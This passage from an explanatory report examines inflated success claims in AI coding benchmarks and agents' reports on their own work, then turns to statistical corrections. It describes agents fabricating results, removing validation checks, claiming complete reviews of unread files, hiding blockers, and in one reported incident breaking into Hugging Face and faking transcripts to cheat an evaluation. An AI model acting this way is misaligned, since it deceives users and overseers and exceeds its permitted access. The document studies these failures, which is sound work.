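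Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the AI's unreliability. Results can differ in other settings. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 96 Google engineers on a single complex task, in which AI reduced the time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval.

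METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

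The researchers consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated time savings of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted large gains. This supports the suspicion that AI would have helped more on the missing tasks.

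The first trial is a poor guide to the present speed of work with AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. The trial is still valuable evidence about people's beliefs, because METR knows of no other study that compared workers' estimates with the results of a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure.

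People's estimates also depend on how they interpret "faster". METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers could be right, since a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build a chart that would otherwise have taken a day, but might not have bothered to make it without AI.

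The survey had no measured result to check the answers against. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

### How a wrong patch can pass

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for AI programming, uses tests instead of personal estimates. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code).

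The benchmark then runs tests from the project, some of which fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the others already passed and should still pass. The AI system cannot see the tests, and the task counts as solved only if the patch passes all of them. Most research on these tests uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers screened 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

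A faulty patch can pass because the tests leave out a case that matters. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a curve-fitting function that was supposed to handle missing data. The project's test covered only data with both the *x* and *y* values missing. One AI patch passed this test but produced an error when only *x* values were missing.

A patch can also hide a problem without solving it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a geometry program that sometimes rejected ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The AI's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in those circumstances. The program then accepted the ordinary points, but also points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

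The benchmark's software further weakened the tests. It ran only the test files that the developers had changed when they fixed the problem, so a patch could break another part of the project and still pass. The program that read the test results also mishandled names that spanned more than one line. With a corrected version, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as successes.

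### Stronger tests and lower scores

Wang and colleagues checked 877 passing patches from three AI systems. They ran all of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the developers' patch passed. They then had a language model write new tests to compare each AI patch with the developers' patch, and these tests found differences in 29.6% of cases.

A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, because the problem report may leave some behavior unspecified. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Counting only the definite errors, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If the 51 uncertain patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

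*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more aggressive search for errors. A language model wrote tests for code that the existing tests had not covered. It also wrote plausible but deliberately wrong patches, then added tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new tests, and UTBoost's added tests for comparison, on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading systems.

| Check | Passing patches examined | Share found wrong | Average fall in score, percentage points |
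|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| All the developers' tests | 877 | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' full estimate | 877 | 11.0% | about 6 |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% | 14.6 |

UTBoost's tests rejected 105 patches, while SWE-ABS's tests rejected 2,184, about 21 times as many. A check may therefore find few false successes because its tests are too weak to catch them. Under the SWE-ABS tests, the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, an inflation ratio of 1.27, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

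Stronger tests can reject correct patches. The SWE-ABS researchers inspected their new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the results in the table. Leaving the 53 tasks out of the check would reduce the share of wrong patches to 15.2% and the average fall in score to 11.2 points. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which suggests that most rejections were not about trivial details.

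### Patches that maintainers would merge

Open-source developers submit changes to a project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge them into the main code. Maintainers want a patch to work, but also to be readable and follow the project's conventions.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automated tests with human review on a small sample. An AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first productivity trial. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of those did not do the job correctly, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers did not maintain the projects, and four passing patches are too few to support a reliable rate.

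For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, although the maintainers knew that some authors were human. They could sometimes have guessed, because AI code often has a recognizable style and some maintainers may have remembered the human patches.

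The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them, so rejection of an AI patch did not necessarily mean that the AI had failed. To correct for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turned a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjustment reduced the average gap between test scores and merge rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

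The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's published confidence intervals do not account for this uncertainty. With it included, an observed merge rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate from 42% to 62%.

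The AI models had one attempt at each task, while human developers can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. But it also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the AI patches easier to accept.

### Tests that reject correct patches

In its main calculation, METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. But METR had not chosen these patches at random.

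OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 tasks (59.4%).

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
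| Tests require features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail. In another, the developers had fixed three problems at once and written tests for all three, but the description covered only one.

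The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks that its model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the 500, but they could still offset much of the inflation from weak tests. The SWE-ABS tests reduced the leading system's score to 62.2%. At the extreme, if that system had also written correct patches for all 82 flawed tasks and the original tests had rejected every one, its true score would be 78.6%, almost the same as the reported 78.8%.

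OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that the engineers had considered almost impossible. In one case, the model mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and connected it with a later version of the software. A patch written from memory may work, so it is not necessarily a false success, but it is poor evidence that the model could solve a new problem.

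OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks. An AI-assisted review flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and others were too weak, which can let incorrect code pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review, so the benchmark's apparent risk of false successes also depended on the choice of auditor.

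### Working code and usable code

A maintainer's rejection does not always mean that the tests were wrong. If the patch fails to solve the problem or breaks other code, it is a false success, because the tests were supposed to detect those faults. But when a maintainer rejects a working patch because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions, the test results are correct and the maintainer is using a stricter definition of success.

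METR asked the maintainers for their main reason for each rejection, and the mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's patches were faulted only for poor code quality. Two models with the same gap between test scores and merge rates could therefore have different weaknesses.

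Small complaints about style probably do not explain the whole gap. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the AI models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

A patch that isn't ready to merge can still be useful. In METR's 2025 comparison, staff estimated that the patches passing the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to repair. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks. A developer who started from such a patch might save about 50 minutes, minus the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work. The productivity trials included that extra time, which is easy to leave out when estimating how much AI has helped.

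## AI agents that report on their own work

An AI agent that writes a patch usually also writes the first report on it. The agent may read files, edit code and run commands for hours, then end with a short message about what it did. The user may then merge the code or start the next job without repeating the work, since that would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Sometimes another agent reads the message and includes the claims in its own report.

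The software that runs an AI agent normally keeps a transcript of every command the agent ran and its output. Researchers can compare the agent's report with the transcript and also test the finished work. Bomber crews in 1941, by contrast, left little evidence apart from their own accounts and a few photographs.

### Four kinds of error

An agent may claim a result that does not exist. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which models fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

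An agent may overestimate the chance that its work is right. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research problems, describes one that called its work "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method. The agent made its optimistic statements after changing code or starting new jobs, rather than after checking the results.

An agent may leave an obstacle out of its report. For example, if it cannot find a file it needs, it may do the rest of the job and hand over the result without mentioning the missing file.

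An agent may also hide a shortcut. OpenAI's audits found models that removed validation checks that were blocking their progress. If an agent does this and reports only that the program now runs, the user has no reason to look for the missing check.

A transcript can expose a fabricated result, an omitted obstacle or a hidden shortcut. Overconfidence is harder to detect, because an agent can describe every step accurately and still wrongly conclude that its work is correct.

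*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies coding agents' claims that did not match their work. Of these, 235 (69%) overstated the success of the task. In one case, the agent's code passed 225 tests, and the agent uploaded it and reported "Done". But the agent had put the code in the wrong place, so the change the user asked for was still missing. In 56 claims, the agent treated a completed step or a limited check as proof of a wider result. These figures count kinds of misreport and do not measure how often agents misreport.

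### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and explain how they had chosen what to cover. The five tasks included a security audit of billing software and a check of mathematical proofs. Each model could process every set at once, so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room.

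The transcripts showed which files each agent had opened. An agent got credit for a whole file if it had seen one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of the runs. An LLM judge then sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews into three groups. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
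|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Overall, 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, because they either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 had almost the same rate (75% and 76%), but Fable's misleading reports nearly always made a false claim, while Grok's usually just left out the gap. Counting only false claims would have made Grok look far more honest than Fable.

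If the agents also claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where they had opened every file, they made 775 such claims in total, an inflation ratio of 2.1.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to see whether the skipped material mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but they warned the user in their reports. These admissions were especially common in the review of proofs, where the defects were hard to find, so the higher figure does not mean that these agents were less careful.

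Some agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which report back to them. In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Using them increased the share of complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models' reports were misleading more often with subagents than without, and the GPT models' reports were misleading nearly every time in both conditions. The main agent may know the subagents' work only from their reports. Anthropic acknowledges in its published test results for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

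These rates come from tasks designed to be demanding, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. The researchers refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against Anthropic's models. But Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports (59%).

### Success claims on failed tasks

An agent can also take every action it reports and still fail at the task. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compares agents' claims with an independent check of whether a robot completed its task. The agents wrote code to control the robot and judged the outcome from camera images and sensor readings. Each of three configurations made 75 attempts. The counts below were calculated from the published figures.

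| Configuration | Real successes | Claimed successes | Failures claimed as successes | Inflation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 57 | 3 of 20 (15%) | 1.04 |
| 2 | 37 | 49 | 13 of 38 (34%) | 1.32 |
| 3 | 34 | 41 | 11 of 41 (27%) | 1.21 |

The agents reported only two of the 126 real successes as failures, so almost all their errors overstated success. The false-success rates would probably have been higher if every attempt had ended with a claim. An attempt could run out of time or steps before the agent gave a verdict, and the third configuration made no claim in 18 of its 41 failures. Among the failures that ended with a claim, the second and third configurations both reported success 48% of the time.

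*RUIBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, found higher rates. Anthropic's Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed attempts and OpenAI's Codex in 71%. When the software told agents which individual actions had failed, the share of failures reported as complete fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatically retrying those actions lowered it to 75%, but the agents did not complete more tasks. The three percentages would match 14, 13 and 12 out of 16 failures, so each drop may represent only one attempt.

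Agents also make false claims about ordinary computer work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines the model Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The agent failed 45 tasks and wrote a final report on 35 of them. In all 35 reports, it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work.

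The agents could not see the tests used to judge their success, so they had to devise their own checks. An agent that misunderstands a requirement may write a test with the same misunderstanding, and its work will pass. The agent could then truthfully report that it had checked its work, but the check would be weak evidence that the work was correct. Wrong patches can also pass human-written tests, but at least the agent has not written those tests to fit its own solution.

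An agent that claims too early to have finished a task may have done most of it or very little. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit on long tasks, and agents had done most of the work in some of the 124 runs they ended early. Kimi K2.6, however, stopped with an average score of only 0.11. A pass-or-fail test would treat both cases as equally false claims.

One remedy is to require a separate auditor to approve an agent's work before the task can end, as in the system that *StructAgent* (2026) describes. In one task, an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet and declared the job finished after eight. The auditor rejected the claim and accepted the work only when all 21 cells contained cities. A plausible but incorrect city would have been harder to catch than an empty cell.

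### Confidence before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that an agent would solve a programming task. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and three of the most capable models at the time. Separate copies of the agent's model made the estimates, so the assessor had not written the patch it was judging. Some copies were given only the task and the code, some an unfinished attempt, and some the final patch, but none could run the tests.

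| Model | Real success rate | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After the task | After searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | about 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | about 47% |

The last column follows from the average reductions that Kaddour and colleagues report. Before the task, Gemini's average estimate was 99%.

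The agents' estimates of success fell as the work went on, so the size of the gap depended on when they were asked. GPT's and Gemini's estimates were closest to the real rate three-quarters of the way through, while Claude's went from 10 points too high at the halfway mark to 10 points too low. But GPT's and Claude's estimates fell by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed, so the drop was little help in identifying failures.

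The researchers measured how well the estimates separated successes from failures by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random estimates would give 0.50. Before the task, the figures were 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After the task, when the assessors could inspect the patch, the figures fell to 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. These drops could be due to chance, but seeing the finished work did not clearly help any of the models.

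A plausible patch may distract an assessor from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, the assessor put the chance of success at 45% because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a patch whose logic looked sound, another copy of the assessor put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

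Kaddour and colleagues then told assessors to look for bugs instead of asking them whether the patch was correct. In one case this lowered the estimate for a faulty patch from 85% to 25%, because the assessor found a later part of the program that would discard the new information. But GPT's estimates fell by about as much for good patches (11 percentage points) as for bad ones (12), so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. Claude's fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that searching for bugs helped those models find faults. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the search cost more than twice as much.

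Having a fresh copy of the model assess the patch therefore did not remove the overconfidence. The agent that wrote the patch was never asked to assess it, so the study cannot show whether a fresh copy does better. Switching to a different model did not solve the problem either, because all the assessors were overconfident. GPT favored its own patches, but Gemini favored GPT's patches too. Before the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

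Faults in the benchmark could explain part of the gap. OpenAI's human reviewers later flagged 34% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as broken. At the extreme, if 34 of these 100 tasks had tests that wrongly rejected a correct patch, the real success rates would be 69% for GPT, 56% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. That would close the gap after the task for Claude and nearly close it for GPT, but Gemini's estimate would still be 21 points too high. The true correction must be smaller, because some of the broken tests were too weak rather than too strict.

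A model's internal activity may be better evidence of its success than the estimates it writes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used the internal activity of three small models to predict whether they would complete programming and database tasks. These predictions were more accurate than those based on the models' output. People outside the developer can use this method only on models whose internal activity they can access.

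### What developers have found

Developers publish most major models with a system card that describes the model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of having completed a task, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the model's misaligned behaviors.

The rates in these cards can look very different from those in outside studies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol did something seriously objectionable, such as making up research results, in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work. In Smyth and colleagues' study, 95% of the same model's reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. These figures are compatible. OpenAI counted only behavior that a reasonable user would strongly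 object to and divided by all tasks, including those the model completed properly. Smyth and colleagues used difficult tasks and divided only by the incomplete reviews.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model reported its work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes did not accurately disclose its actions.

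OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol, that November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the omissions, but people who use the models through other software may not get those instructions. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen gives no rates, and a doubling from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 20% to 40%.

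In a Gray Swan test of shortcuts, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited a loophole instead of doing the task in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both did so in 4.1% of cases. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model can therefore take very few shortcuts and still be worse than its predecessor at mentioning obstacles.

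Undetected shortcuts can greatly inflate a model's measured ability. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a person would need. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if it counted rule-breaking attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable.

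A model may also recognize that it is in a developer's test, a problem that aircrews' cameras did not have. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. It is not obvious whether such recognition makes tests overstate or understate how well models behave. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Even so, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

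### Rewards for apparent success

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose a grader reads only the final report and gives ten points to one that claims a complete review and six to one that admits a gap. An agent that skips files and claims to have read them all gets ten points, so training favors the false report over the honest one. Reading every file would also earn ten points, but it takes more work, and the agent may run out of time.

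Smyth and colleagues also consider how a model could learn to make false claims of completion even if the grader made no mistakes. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work, its claim of completion would have been true every time it received a high score. Training would then not have taught the model to stop making the claim when the work was incomplete. Letting the grader see the transcript would correct the scores in the first example, but it would not help here unless the training also included harder tasks.

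The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders having rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, and 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. The new training may have helped with impossible tasks, but Smyth and colleagues' tasks were merely long.

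Other evidence is indirect. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate. They also cite METR's finding that cheating was most common on its hardest tasks, which require the most work. But Smyth and colleagues did not test whether rewards caused the false claims they observed. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models, some with graders that could see the transcripts and some with graders that could not.

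Some overstatements can also be explained without rewards for false reports. The assessors in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were overconfident about patches they had not written, and some of their mistakes look like misjudgments of unfamiliar code. But misjudging code cannot explain why an agent claims to have read a file it never opened.

A grader that checks transcripts can catch such claims only if the transcripts are accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. According to METR's investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked commands.

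## Measuring the inflation and correcting for it

A loss record, a wrecked tank or an agent's transcript can show that a particular report was wrong. Estimating how inflated a whole count is requires checking a sample of attempts against better evidence and extrapolating to the rest. Epidemiologists have long done this with imperfect medical tests, and researchers now use the same methods on LLM judges.

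### Choosing what to check

The reference standard must cover the same attempts as the original reports, use the same definition of success and be independent of the reports being tested. The British estimates of damage to German oil plants in 1940 were not independent, because they assumed that the bomber crews had found the plants. The checkers also need an "unknown" category. Counting all the unknown cases first as successes and then as failures gives the highest and lowest possible number of successes.

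People who suspect inflation naturally re-examine the reported successes, as NATO's analysts did after the war in Kosovo. This measures precision but does not measure how many successes were missed. The assessor in the earlier example reports 90% of real successes and 5% of real failures as successes, which gives 135 reported successes in 1,000 attempts when 100 are real. A check of all 135 would find 90 real ones, a precision of 67%. The result would be the same if the assessor had missed 110 successes instead of 10, but then 200 attempts would have worked and the reported total would be too low.

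The checkers therefore have to sample the 865 reported failures as well. A random 100 of these would contain about one missed success on average, from which the checkers would correctly estimate about nine in all. But there is a 29% chance that the sample would contain none, and if it contained three, they would estimate 26. When missed successes are this rare, estimating recall takes a large sample of reported failures.

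The results also need weighting. Suppose the checkers examine 100 reported successes, of which 67 are real, and 100 reported failures, of which one is a missed success. The sample then contains 132 real failures, 33 of them reported as successes, so the unweighted false-success rate is 25%. But each reported failure in the sample represents 8.65 reported failures in the full set, while each reported success represents only 1.35 reported successes. With these weights, the false-success rate is 4.9%, close to the true 5%.

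Comparing the verdicts of several automated graders can help people decide which replies to label. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight graders rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies with human labels and all eight accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real successes. The 918 contained at most three, since one of the graders missed only three successes overall. A team with little time could label the 112 disputed replies and a random sample of the 918, in case all the graders had missed the same kind of success.

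### Hiding the first verdict

A checker who knows the first verdict may be influenced by it. The organizers can hide the verdict by mixing reported successes and failures in random order and removing the names of the attacker and the model. If a batch contains only reported successes, checkers can infer the verdict without being told.

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from clinical trials, where a "blinded" assessor is one who does not know which treatment a patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, usually a subjective one such as whether a wound had healed. It left out trials in which a blinded committee reviewed the unblinded doctors' assessments, because such committees often know the first assessment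 or see only the events the doctors reported.

| Group | Treatment failures found by blinded assessors | Found by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Comparison | 686 | 563 | −18% |
| Both | 1,335 | 984 | −26% |

The unblinded assessors were more optimistic about both groups, but especially about patients who had received the new treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured the effect with odds ratios, which divide the odds of failure in the treatment group by those in the comparison group. The odds of failure are the number of patients who fail divided by the number who do not. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36% on this scale, with an odds ratio 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

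Comparing two groups removes some of the assessors' optimism, because the optimism affects both groups' results. An attack success rate usually has no comparison group, so all of the optimism remains in the rate.

Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In some trials, however, the blinded assessors saw only photographs while the unblinded assessors examined the patient, so the blinded assessors were not always in a better position to judge.

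Eight years later, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which Hróbjartsson also worked on, found no average difference between blinded and unblinded trials. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the unblinded trials' odds ratios were on average 1.01 times those of the blinded trials (0.86 to 1.18).

The 2012 study compared two assessments of the same patients. The 2020 study compared different trials on the same medical question, some with blinded assessors and some without, so other differences between the trials could affect the result. For example, trials with blinded assessors were more likely to have properly concealed upcoming treatment assignments. Moustgaard and colleagues expected such differences to make unblinded trials look more biased. But they could not rule out the reverse, because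 unblinded trials may also be less strict about whether patients follow the treatment, which would make its benefit look smaller. Misclassifying trials as blinded or unblinded would also tend to hide a real effect of blinding.

Comparing assessments within a trial avoids most of these problems, but few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be unusual.

The two results are closer than they look, because an average ratio between 0.86 and 0.96 would fit both confidence intervals. Some comparisons between trials also do find an effect. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier studies and found ratios of 0.86 within trials and 0.82 between trials, but reported low confidence in the second figure. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia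 and colleagues, 2024) put the ratio for subjective outcomes at 0.69 and rated the certainty of that evidence as high.

Unblinded assessors probably exaggerate subjective outcomes on average, but nobody can predict by how much in a particular study. The ratios in the 21 trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average ratio as a correction factor, and the fixed discounts on pilots' claims in 1991 had the same weakness. They also warn against checking unblinded assessments against a small blinded subsample, because this has little chance of detecting the bias. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever feasible.

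### From the reported rate back to the true rate

Once a check has measured recall (*r*) and the false-success rate (*f*), anyone can estimate the true rate *p* from the reported rate *R*. The reported rate is *r·p* + *f*·(1 − *p*), which rearranges to *f* + *p*·(*r* − *f*). Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *r* − *f* gives

*p* = (*R* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the assessor with 135 reported successes in 1,000 attempts, it gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.10, the true rate.

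A common shortcut is to multiply the reported rate by precision. Here that gives 0.135 × 0.667, or 0.09, the rate of real successes that the assessor found. Dividing by recall accounts for the real successes it missed and gives the true rate of 0.10.

This second route works only if the precision comes from the same set of attempts, because precision changes with the true rate. Suppose the assessor moves on to a batch in which half the attempts work, and reports 47.5% of the batch as successes. With the old precision, the calculation would give a true rate of 35%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50%, provided *r* and *f* have stayed the same.

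In practice, people estimate *r* and *f* from a limited number of human labels, and the formula magnifies any error in those estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which is the square of its standard error:

[*R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²·*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of attempts that the assessor judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of real failures and real successes in the labeled sample. As *r* approaches *f*, the denominator approaches zero and the uncertainty grows without limit. The table applies the formula to four assessors who each judged 1,000 attempts, with a true success rate of 10% and a labeled sample of 100 real failures and 100 real successes.

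| Recall (*r*) | False-success rate (*f*) | *r* − *f* | Reported rate | Corrected rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 13.5% | 10% ± 5 points |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 36% | 10% ± 14 points |
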